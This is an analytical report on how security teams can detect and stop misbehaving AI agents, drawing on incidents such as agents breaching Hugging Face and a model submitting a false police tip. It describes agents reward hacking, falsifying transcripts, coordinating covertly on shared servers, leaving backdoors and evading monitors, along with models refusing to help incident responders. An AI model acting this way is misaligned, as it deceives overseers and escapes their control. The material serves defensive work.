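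Elastic couldn't tell from the telemetry whether the activity was a developer publishing a dashboard with an agent's help or something more serious. It advises against automatically closing such alerts just because a trusted agent started the activity. That advice seems right, since the tunnel exposed the laptop even if the developer had asked for all of it.

Exempting an agent by program name is especially risky because malware can use the same name. In Sophos's casework, attackers used the Claude brand as a lure in 26 incidents, and one malicious program was called claude.exe. A company that exempts an agent should at least check the publisher's digital signature.

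*Tuning by process lineage* is more selective because it takes into account the chain of programs that started a process. A rule can ignore package installations by a coding agent on a build machine but still flag them on an accountant's laptop. Elastic recommends this for routine steps that trigger many alerts, while keeping its rules on outcomes active for every agent. Sophos likewise wants to keep blocking some actions whatever program starts them, including decrypting browser credentials and writing to the startup folder.

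This approach needs continual maintenance. Somebody has to decide which combinations of agent, action and machine are routine, and revise those decisions when a vendor changes its product. Canale and Soulis had to correct their catalogue of AI tools because one product had begun using a folder that they had treated as evidence of another. Rules that depend on process lineage can also stop working when the lineage changes. In Elastic's case, a tunnelling program first ran under a shell and later under the Mac's service manager, so a rule that checked only for the agent among the program's parent processes could have stopped matching.

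Knowing which service a program contacts makes lineage more useful. When Canale and Soulis added this information, their detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and detected all twelve agents in most runs. But they had changed two of its rules after seeing earlier results, so the test was partly a check on their own corrections. A SOC can use the detector to identify agents and apply the right rules to them, but not to decide whether they are misbehaving.

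*Giving agents their own identities and machines* addresses the cause of the confusion. Huntress' *AI Agent Security Risks* warns that a company whose tools identify only the computer, not the individual agents on it, must "allow everything or block everything." Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted access. If the company keeps employees' saved logins off that machine, an agent has little reason to decrypt browser credentials there, so the alert becomes rare again. On the employee's own laptop, the old rules again monitor mostly human activity.

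Isolating an agent takes more work than exempting it, and it makes some agents less useful, because developers often want an agent to use the browser and logins they already have. Isolation can also remove telemetry. When Canale and Soulis ran Claude Cowork in a Linux environment inside Windows, their detector, which ran on the Windows side, missed it in every run. The company therefore also needs sensors inside the isolated machine.

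*Automated triage* keeps the rules unchanged and uses software to examine the alerts before a person does. Intezer's product automatically closed 81.7 percent of the AI-related alerts, escalated 5.4 percent (about 3,900) to analysts, and marked the rest for follow-up. At the design company Figma, agents that search past incidents and check company systems help engineers resolve complex alerts about 70 percent faster, according to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026).

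Triage software is a second detector, and it also makes errors. Suppose it passes on 90 percent of the true alerts in the first example and 5 percent of the false ones. Analysts then receive about 8.5 true alerts and 50 false ones a day, so precision rises from 0.9 to 15 percent. But the SOC also misses roughly one more harmful session a day, and it won't notice unless someone rechecks a sample of the closed alerts.

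Intezer doesn't publish the share of real problems that its triage closes by mistake, but its figures give some reason to ask for it. The software judged 79.8 percent of the AI-related alerts benign but closed 81.7 percent, so it must have closed at least 1,400 alerts that it had not judged benign. It also gave a suspicious or malicious verdict to at least 14 percent of the alerts that Fishbein finally classed as noise.

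In *Alert fatigue is costing you*, Intezer makes a good case against ignoring alerts labeled low severity, the easiest form of triage. It found that nearly 1 percent of confirmed incidents came from alerts first labeled low or informational. On endpoints, the figure was nearly 2 percent. High severity labels are unreliable too. A single rule at one customer produced 55 percent of the AI-related alerts rated critical, and a coding agent setting up a command shell had triggered it.

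### Rules that stay quiet during harmless work

Rules written for human intruders can still be useful for agents, because some are much less noisy than others. Fishbein found that among the noisiest rules, the benign share of alerts ranged from 77 to 99 percent. An analyst who investigates 100 alerts would find about 23 that deserve attention with one rule and only one with another. A further rule was wrong only 37 percent of the time, mainly because it flagged agents that users had started with the permission prompts switched off.

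A SOC with limited staff can find more harmful sessions with a narrow rule than with a sensitive one. If its analysts can investigate 50 alerts a day and pick them at random from the 1,009 that the first detector raises, they will find a harmful session about every other day (50 × 0.0094 = 0.47 a day). A narrow rule that catches only 30 percent of harmful sessions but flags 0.001 percent of harmless ones gives them three true alerts and one false alert a day. They then find about six times as many harmful sessions and have time to investigate alerts from other rules.

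The narrow rule still misses seven of the ten, so the SOC needs several rules, each aimed at a different kind of harm. Sophos' data suggest where to look for them. Blocking rules other than those for credential theft, suspicious execution and a group aimed at little-known programs together made up only about 11 percent of its count. They include the rule on the startup folder, which Sophos wouldn't expect a coding agent to trigger. The connection to Tor that exposed the agents at the UK's AI Security Institute was also out of place in the tests they were taking.

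How rare an action is depends on the agent's job as well as the detection rule. A port sweep would be very strange from an agent that processes invoices, but on 27 June responders in OpenAI's research network could attribute one to a security test and let it continue. Alerts from the same rule may therefore need an immediate response in one part of a company and be a low priority in another.

Analysts can also wait for more evidence before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and that ignoring them all makes the system useless, and proposes policies based on waiting as a middle course. A second detector could provide the extra evidence. If it is independent of the first and equally good, about 9 harmful sessions and 10 harmless ones will trigger both each day, and precision will rise from 0.9 percent to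 47 percent. The gain is smaller if ordinary agent work tends to trigger both.

Large security companies already filter in steps. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike identifies more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads. Repeated filtering can evidently make a very noisy stream manageable, though the ratio doesn't measure how many attacks the filters discard.

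## Misbehaviour within an agent's own permissions

Some harmful actions match no detection rule, however a team tunes it, because the agent can carry them out with the access it already has. These cases are the hardest test of two assumptions behind reusing methods built for human intruders: that harmful actions leave records that somebody reads, and that they resemble what human intruders do.

An agent's accounts, tools and sandbox nearly always let it do more than its operator's instructions, and the purpose behind them, allow. Misbehaviour within permissions consists of actions that the operator would object to, but that require no break-in because every system involved grants the request.

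Bollinger and colleagues use two threat models, one of which is an agent that an institution deploys legitimately but that then goes beyond its intended limits. They consider this more urgent than an agent that escapes, because current systems already have the abilities it requires. In their example, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and chose to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. An outage is obvious without a detector, but other cases can be much harder to notice.

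### What the logs would contain

| Misbehaviour | Records it would leave | Why an intrusion rule may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the answer to a task instead of solving it | Web requests; commands that read old versions of files | Programmers do both all day |
| Reporting tests that the agent never ran | The report, but no entry for a test program | Most rules respond to an event, and here an event is missing |
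| Submitting flawed code | The change, its approval and the build | Each step follows the approved process |
| Reading private data without a reason | A database query from a valid account | The account has permission to make the query |
| Leaving messages for other agents in shared storage | Uploads and downloads with a valid credential | The storage exists for uploads and downloads |

Kill-chain analysis adds little, because these cases involve no delivery or installation and may consist of a single step. Decoys trigger no alarm as long as the agent works with the real files it was given. A team could plant a fake employee in the payroll database to detect an agent that reads the whole table, but this would also trigger an alarm when an agent has a good reason to read it.

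Telemetry can exist in all five cases, so the first premise holds in a narrow sense. But it seldom includes the information that would show an action is wrong, such as the task the agent was given or the quality of its code. At the financial firm Patel describes, the AI assistant's payroll queries looked like other authorised queries until an audit.

The first row is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI found that its agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. It adds that developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts in training. An analyst with only a web log would find it even harder to tell the two apart.

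Other reward hacking does go beyond an agent's permissions. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the settings that control who else has such rights. Its motive was much the same as in the quieter cases, but security teams already watch for such changes because intruders make them too. A conventional rule might well have raised an alert, provided that a sensor covered the agent's container.

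Detecting a false report requires comparing two records that each look normal on their own. For example, an agent might report that all 240 tests passed when the sensor on its machine recorded no test program running that day. Bollinger and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison between what a system tells its operators and what it does, rating its value as high and its feasibility as medium. They had outside observers in mind, so the comparison should be easier for an operator that holds both records.

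Flawed code is harder, because a mistake and sabotage can look identical in the repository. Code review or testing may catch either, but the SOC usually isn't involved in those. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic presents case studies that include an agent altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Anthropic offers these as examples for developers to build tests and safeguards around, so they don't show how often agents do such things at work. Bollinger and colleagues warn that people review an agent's output less critically as the agent proves useful. Reviewers may therefore pay the least attention to the agents with the most access.

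### Messages that look like ordinary traffic

The notes that OpenAI's agents left on the package server are the best-documented case of misbehaviour that began within permissions. In May, the agents wrote and read the notes with the credential they had been given. Wijk and colleagues report that using the main message board in July required only the permissions for installing packages, and they understand that the server was not designed to stop its users from communicating. Within a few hours of the first message on that board, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages.

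This would have appeared in the server's log as an authorised account using a server meant for agents. The volume might have stood out, and conventional tools had more to detect when some of the agents later broke in. But a short note from one agent to another matched none of the usual signs of an intrusion.

OpenAI's later reviews suggest that such a channel can start innocently. Some agents in training wrote notes to shared systems as external memory or to test how a system worked. Others found the notes, inferred that more agents were present, and began collaborating there. OpenAI believes the habit came from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful. A security team would have had trouble explaining what was wrong with the first note.

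Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports another case, which OpenAI confirmed in September. A group called the Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki. The agents had been doing a web research task and used the site to communicate. OpenAI's network logs might have shown only agents visiting a public website, which was part of their job. The posts were more informative because the agents identified themselves in them as coming from OpenAI.

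### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four categories. One is running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, which resembles an ordinary intrusion. Two others involve getting around restrictions on data or on a tool. The fourth is submitting a sensitive form on a real website, which requires no break-in.

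Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the submission to 18 July. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It also claimed to recall someone in the area who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

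The date of discovery is less well supported. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small news site, says that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and that neither the company nor the police had known about it before. If so, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic's public report does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would.

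An intrusion rule would have had almost nothing to match. Anthropic's network records would have shown a connection to a public website from an agent whose task was to use public websites. The police received a tip through a form open to anyone. They say the tip was flagged as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. That prevented harm, but a spam label doesn't show that a company's AI test has gone wrong.

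Anthropic's instructions did not clearly forbid the model from sending police a false homicide tip. They barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Most people would know without being told that they must not invent a witness in a murder case, but a detection rule needs a condition that software can check, and "destructive" is not one. A rule against submitting any form would have been easy to write, but it would also have flagged harmless searches and newsletter sign-ups.

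Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. That is a fair description of what happened, although a detective who had followed up the false tip might have wasted days on it. Treating such cases as less severe may also help explain how long the tip went unnoticed. The company's wider transcript search, described on 9 September in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A reviewer looking for break-ins could have passed over the false tip even if the search covered it.

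Bot Mutiny reports that by the time Anthropic disclosed the tip, it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute has made a similar change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests when it tested Mythos 5 but no longer is. With that access, the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and the institute have thus limited what agents can do, which works even when nobody can write a rule for which actions are allowed.

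### Reading what the agent wrote

The tip was discovered because the test logs recorded what the model did. Transcripts contain much of the information that ordinary telemetry lacks. A reviewer can check whether a database query was relevant to the task, or read a note that telemetry would record only as an upload. Employers can read an employee's emails and interview the employee afterwards, but they have nothing comparable to an agent's written reasoning.

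OpenAI has used such records on a large scale. After the July incident, it reviewed past runs and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed the systems around them. OpenAI found that this probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Some agents were rewarded for work they completed this way, which would have reinforced the behaviour.

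The reviews also measured unauthorised communication between agents during one training run. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Security tools that count events, as many do, can miss this kind of change. If agents left 1,000 unauthorised notes a week throughout training while the number that passed on such data rose from 5 to 50, an alarm based on the total would not go off. A person or model would have to read the notes to discover the increase.

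OpenAI reports these trends without error rates, and its figures on communication come from a single training run. OpenAI also identified the trends only after the Hugging Face attack, so they are better evidence of what reading transcripts can recover in hindsight than of how quickly a live monitor would have reacted.

Few organisations can read every transcript closely. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer, and that harder tasks could also raise the chance. Reviewers could therefore start with long transcripts of tasks that the agent had trouble completing.

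Reviewing only actions that look risky takes fewer resources, but it can miss misbehaviour within an agent's permissions. In the auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model examines tool calls that require elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested from the July incident. Those runs involved break-ins, however. An agent that misreports its test results or reads a payroll table it is allowed to read may never trigger the review.

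Agents' written reasoning is useful only while it is candid. OpenAI's models have been candid so far, and the company describes them as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated grader. But later models may write less openly, especially if developers train them in a way that penalises incriminating reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour.

### When the agent's own record is false

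Wijk and colleagues found that some of the agents in the July incident had also falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, or about 90 if that rate applies to the whole set of 1,300. The falsified parts included records of tool calls, which are supposed to show what an agent did. All the falsification the researchers found was small in scale.

OpenAI's account sounds more reassuring. OpenAI says that agents tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

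The two statements appear to contradict each other, but both could be true. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record from the transcripts that the investigators received. Alternatively, the log may have reached the monitor exactly as it was written but contained a false entry, in which case the tampering would have misled the reader without altering the log. Neither document shows which explanation is right. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside their remit. Until OpenAI explains how the two sets of records are related, its statement is weak evidence that a monitor can take an agent's tool calls at face value.

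The 7 percent figure shouldn't be applied to agents in general, because the investigators analysed only agents that had used the message board. Many of these were researching ways to fool the automated scorer. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, which gave them an unusual incentive to falsify the transcripts. But any agent that expects to be judged by its transcript has a similar incentive.

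A defender can reduce this risk by keeping a second record where the agent can't change it, such as a log from a sensor on the host machine. OpenAI recommends security controls that are independent of one another, with additional ones in case an agent attacks the controls. Although conventional telemetry can't detect the original misbehaviour, defenders can use it to check whether the transcript is accurate.

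Comparing the transcript with the sensor's log detects invented actions more reliably than omitted ones. A single command can start dozens of programs that a transcript never names, so an unexplained program in the log is weak evidence of falsification. But if a test run appears in the transcript, the sensor should have recorded the test program. A missing entry deserves investigation, provided that the sensor was working and covered the agent's container.

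### How different is this from a human insider?

Security teams have long struggled with employees who misuse their legitimate access. A hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical file makes the same database query as a clerk preparing for an appointment. A programmer can submit sabotaged code through the normal process. Companies respond by limiting access to what each job needs, auditing a sample of queries and requiring a second person to approve important changes. These measures also make sense for agents, and none depends on recognising a break-in.

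Agents may misbehave for less familiar reasons than human insiders do. An insider who deliberately does harm usually has a motive, and a careless one usually breaks a rule that colleagues would recognise. The agent that sent the false tip had no apparent motive, and its written instructions did not clearly forbid what it did. Better instructions may therefore help more with agents than with dishonest employees. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's agents were less than 1 percent as likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's commercial Codex product. This result concerns break-ins, so the effect on misbehaviour within permissions could be smaller.

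Agents can also cooperate more readily than employees. Two employees who want to defraud a company must find each other and risk one reporting the other. OpenAI's agents were meant to work in isolation, yet dozens were exchanging messages within hours. Such cooperation weakens the rule that a second party must approve important changes, because the rule depends on the reviewer judging independently. If one copy of a model writes the code and another approves it, they may have the same blind spots or even use the same message board. A person or a different model is a safer reviewer for important changes.

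The transcript is the main advantage defenders have when monitoring an agent rather than a person, but only if they can access it. A company that uses an agent through a product that doesn't provide transcripts has to judge the agent by its queries, files and finished work, much as it would judge an employee.

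## From alert to stopping the agent

The last premise of the argument for reusing a SOC's methods is that somebody with the authority to stop the agent acts on the alert in time. The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how much time that person has.

### What an hour's delay costs

noze's count of 7,677 actions on 11 July works out at about 5.3 a minute (7,677 / 1,440), so each hour of waiting gave the agents time for some 320 more. Most attempts failed, though, and the pace probably varied over the day. A better measure of the cost is what the agents had gained by a given time. An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC. The timelines from OpenAI and noze give these later gains:

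| Time after the first command | What the agents gained | Actions since the first command, at the day's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 51 min | Cloud credentials from several workers | 590 |
| 3 h 25 min | A private key for the company's code repositories | 1,090 |
| 3 h 46 min | Full control of an underlying machine | 1,200 |
| 4 h 11 min | A key to the company's private network | 1,340 |
| 6 h 36 min | Administrator access to several clusters | 2,110 |

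Hugging Face would have prevented all five if it had cut the agents off within an hour of that first command, although the agents had already stolen some credentials that morning. An alert can easily wait more than an hour in a SOC's queue. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert and this one arrives behind twenty others, she opens it after 200 minutes. By then the agents have the cloud credentials and are five minutes away from getting the repository key.

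OpenAI took even longer on 19 July, when its responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. They also solved an assigned security challenge three minutes before the first runs stopped.

The attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage for its size. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets with answers to security challenges. Delay mostly added to the clean-up work, because the company had to distrust every machine and replace every credential the agents might have touched. An intruder who wanted to destroy data could have done much more harm in the same hours.

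### Correct alerts that stopped nothing

Hugging Face seems to have lost time after its software detected the attack. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the company's AI tools connected several weak signals and identified a wider attack. But they did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team at once. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) gives the same account, but noze blames a lack of correlation during the attack.

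All three summarise the same timeline from Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, the company credits correlation with exposing the intrusion, which suggests that correlation succeeded. If so, Cardiet's verdict that detection worked is fairer than noze's summary suggests, the main fault was a severity label, and better correlation alone would not have brought anyone in sooner.

People at OpenAI did investigate the alerts, so something else must explain the delay. The port sweep of 27 June looked normal because it came from agents whose job was to attack something. But it went beyond their assignment, so its source did not make it acceptable.

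It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that stopping it was unnecessary, which suggests the decision may have belonged to someone else. The company now plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity when agents misbehave. It adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security team might reasonably have considered the message board the responsibility of the researchers who trained the model, and those researchers might have considered the port sweep the security team's responsibility.

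The weekend can't explain much of OpenAI's inaction. All three of its alerts fell on a weekend, and the last came at about five on a Sunday morning in California, where the company is based, but responders took the package server offline on the same Sunday as the second alert. The weekend is a better explanation at Hugging Face, where the alert did not immediately page anyone.

Stopping the run of 27 June would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible ran in tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. A halt would have helped only if it had covered those later tests or given someone time to work out what the message board meant.

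### New rules for paging and stopping

Hugging Face's promise to page a responder within minutes addresses the weekend problem, but only for alerts rated high severity. The July alert wasn't, so the company also had to change how it rates alerts. ZenML reports that certain patterns of behaviour now trigger a critical alert. Hugging Face has also added a tool that flags access tokens used from an unexpected place.

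When OpenAI's monitors find something worrying in an agent's written reasoning, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the slowest case this takes an hour, enough time for about 320 actions at the rate of 11 July. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page.

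Under the pause rule, responders need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule could still fail in a case like the port sweep if responders treat an alert as false because they can explain it. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a list would have required responders to escalate the message board even though they knew which test it came from.

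OpenAI is also developing a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task, which would stop later tests that halting a single run would miss. For detection, OpenAI is installing sensors on host machines and adding decoys as tripwires, along with automated probes that check whether its controls still work. It described much of this as unfinished and published no results, so the main evidence for these measures is still that they address known failures.

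The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) gives broader advice to companies that run agents. It recommends that they name a human owner for each agent and grant shutdown authority in advance, according to co-author Rob T. Lee's summary for SANS, which trains security staff. The alliance is a non-profit that promotes good security practice, and Hugging Face's responders contributed to the document.

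Suppose an invoicing agent starts reading stored passwords at two on a Saturday morning. If its owner has already agreed that the SOC may stop it in such a case, the analyst can do so immediately and explain on Monday. Otherwise, she has to find the owner, who may be asleep, or stop the agent without permission and risk losing her job if it was doing its assigned work.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also recommends an independent emergency shutdown for the riskiest agents. Independence matters because an agent may gain control of the system meant to stop it. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security sensors on 19 July. The alliance also suggests that companies rehearse a scenario in which their own agent attacks somebody else.

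Whoever has the authority to shut down an agent also needs good information. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* notes that a company can't use a kill switch if it doesn't know that it needs to. In July, OpenAI did not know for a week that there was anything to switch off.

### Copies, shared keys and leftovers

When a company locks out an employee, it disables the account, ends any open sessions and takes back the laptop. Unlike the employee, an AI agent can continue in another copy after one session is stopped, because the same model may be running in thousands of sessions.

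OpenAI took ten days to find and stop them all. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and fully blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July, teams had reported shutting down all work involving the experimental model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from that family, which had seen little use.

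When agents share credentials, a company can't lock out only one of them. If a hundred agents use the same key and one misbehaves, revoking the key interrupts the other 99, but leaving it active lets the misbehaving agent continue, perhaps from another session. A company can avoid this choice by giving each run its own short-lived key.

Agents can also leave things behind. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left. Withdrawing the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this. One administrator account that agents created that day remained for more than seven hours after responders began stopping runs.

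Hugging Face had similar trouble with agents from outside the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that agents created highly privileged workloads on 11 servers, set up so that they could return after someone deleted individual copies. Agents also used a stolen key to register devices on the company's private network 181 times, often under new names. Blocking one device would have achieved little while the key still worked.

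Human intruders also leave backdoors, so responders already know to search for them. A human team usually has to come back to use its backdoor, but an unrelated agent may find what a stopped agent left behind while looking for a way to finish its own task. After stopping an agent, the defender therefore needs to check every place the agent could write to, including shared storage that other agents read.

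The victim of someone else's agent can do even less. Hugging Face could close the vulnerable service and cut network access, but only OpenAI could end the runs. The drop in the number of actions on 12 July, from 7,677 to 3,892, is poor evidence that anyone's response was working. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early that day, and they could not establish why.

### Automatic blocks and human review

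Software can stop an agent within seconds, faster than any analyst can, but it will also stop harmless agents. Whether automatic stopping is worthwhile depends on the detector's precision and on how much harm each mistake does.

Let *p* be the share of alerts that are real, *C* the cost of halting a harmless session, and *H* the extra damage a harmful session does while it waits for a person to review the alert. If the software stops harmful sessions in time to prevent that damage, automatic halting pays when:

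p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a mistaken halt wastes 200 dollars of work, and waiting for a person to respond to a real alert allows 100,000 dollars of damage. Automatic halting then saves money on average if more than 0.2 percent of alerts are real. The noisy detector from the earlier example, with a precision of 0.94 percent, meets that threshold. If waiting allows only 10,000 dollars of damage, the threshold rises to about 2 percent and the detector no longer meets it.

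The first result means accepting about a thousand mistaken halts a day, which few companies would tolerate for long. Developers would ask for exemptions or switch the system off. The harm from a halt also varies widely. A coding agent can usually start again, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave the database unusable.

Pausing an agent makes *C* smaller, because a harmless session can resume where it stopped. Software could therefore pause a suspicious session or cut its network access, then leave a person to decide whether to end it, revoke a shared key or stop every run of the same kind. Those later steps affect far more harmless work, so it is worth taking a few extra minutes for a person to review them. Pausing is still risky when an agent controls something urgent, and a company should decide how to handle such exceptions in advance.

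Some automatic controls worked well in July. Two attempts to enter Hugging Face's main production database failed because the database accepted connections only from approved addresses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Other controls blocked an attempt to run code through the company's build system. None of these controls depended on judging the agents' intentions or having an analyst on duty.

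But an agent can keep going after one of its actions is blocked. When OpenAI's network controls refused a connection on 9 July, the agent stayed active and got out another way. An agent refused by an inference hook could do the same if it can try again with different material. Repeated or serious blocks should therefore pause the session or page someone. OpenAI now says several independent controls will raise alerts when agents try to get around its network restrictions, even if the attempts fail.

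Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the decision of 27 June showed. They are most useful for judging whether the agent's task justified an action, and least useful when the rule is simple, such as that a sealed test must never reach the internet.

Recommendations also differ on where to put the controls. Gadi Evron, who co-edited the post-mortem and heads the company Knostic, wants controls inside agents to monitor their actions and decisions, "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing" (quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance). This could help an agent's operator, but Hugging Face had no such access to its attackers. OpenAI's recommendation of several independent controls is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's own record, which can be false.

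### Working out what the agents did

Once the agents are gone, investigators have to work out what they changed. This was difficult at Hugging Face because the agents had scattered code from their security test across the company's systems. Some of it looked much like a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's control of a machine. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* says that responders struggled to tell the test code from a real rootkit and rebuilt any system they were unsure about. In all, they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images, which are trusted copies of its software.

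The logs also contained thousands of lines of incoherent text. Lee warns in his SANS summary that an agent may unintentionally invent evidence on a large scale. For example, an agent might write that it has installed a backdoor when the installation failed. An investigator who believes the note could spend a day looking for a backdoor that never existed. Investigators who learn to ignore such notes could also miss a real one. Checking each claim against a separate log helps, as it does with transcripts.

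There is too much material to check entirely by hand. At two minutes each, 17,600 actions would take one person about 73 eight-hour days. Hugging Face's investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take 26 days to check at the same pace. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as calling a manual reconstruction "impractical".

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends using AI to filter out invented evidence and, where possible, rebuilding systems instead of trying to reconstruct every step. Rebuilding is sensible because responders can replace a machine without first proving that it is infected. But it doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so responders also need to replace keys. ZenML reports that Hugging Face did this even for clusters the agents had not directly entered. A rebuilt system can still have weaknesses, as OpenAI's package server did. Responders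 should copy a machine's storage before wiping it, as OpenAI did with that server, or they may destroy the evidence of how the agents got in.

noze identifies the commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face with its analysis as Claude Opus and Fable. The refusals are understandable, since the same commands can serve an attacker or an investigator and the provider can't easily verify who is asking. They still came when the company most needed the help.

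GLM-5.2, the freely downloadable replacement, helped investigators recover the key to the agents' encoding, which revealed the stolen secrets that a plain search had missed. Because the model ran locally, Hugging Face didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company.

Lee argues that a team should not rely on a provider's promise of special access in place of a model it has already tested. That seems right for a company that can afford the hardware, since a request for an exemption may take longer than the attack. But the test should check whether the model answers accurately, as well as whether it answers at all, because GPT-5.6 Sol made errors when reading transcripts for Wijk and colleagues. A SOC could try its chosen model on an old intrusion that its analysts have already analyzed by hand, and count what the model misses or makes up.
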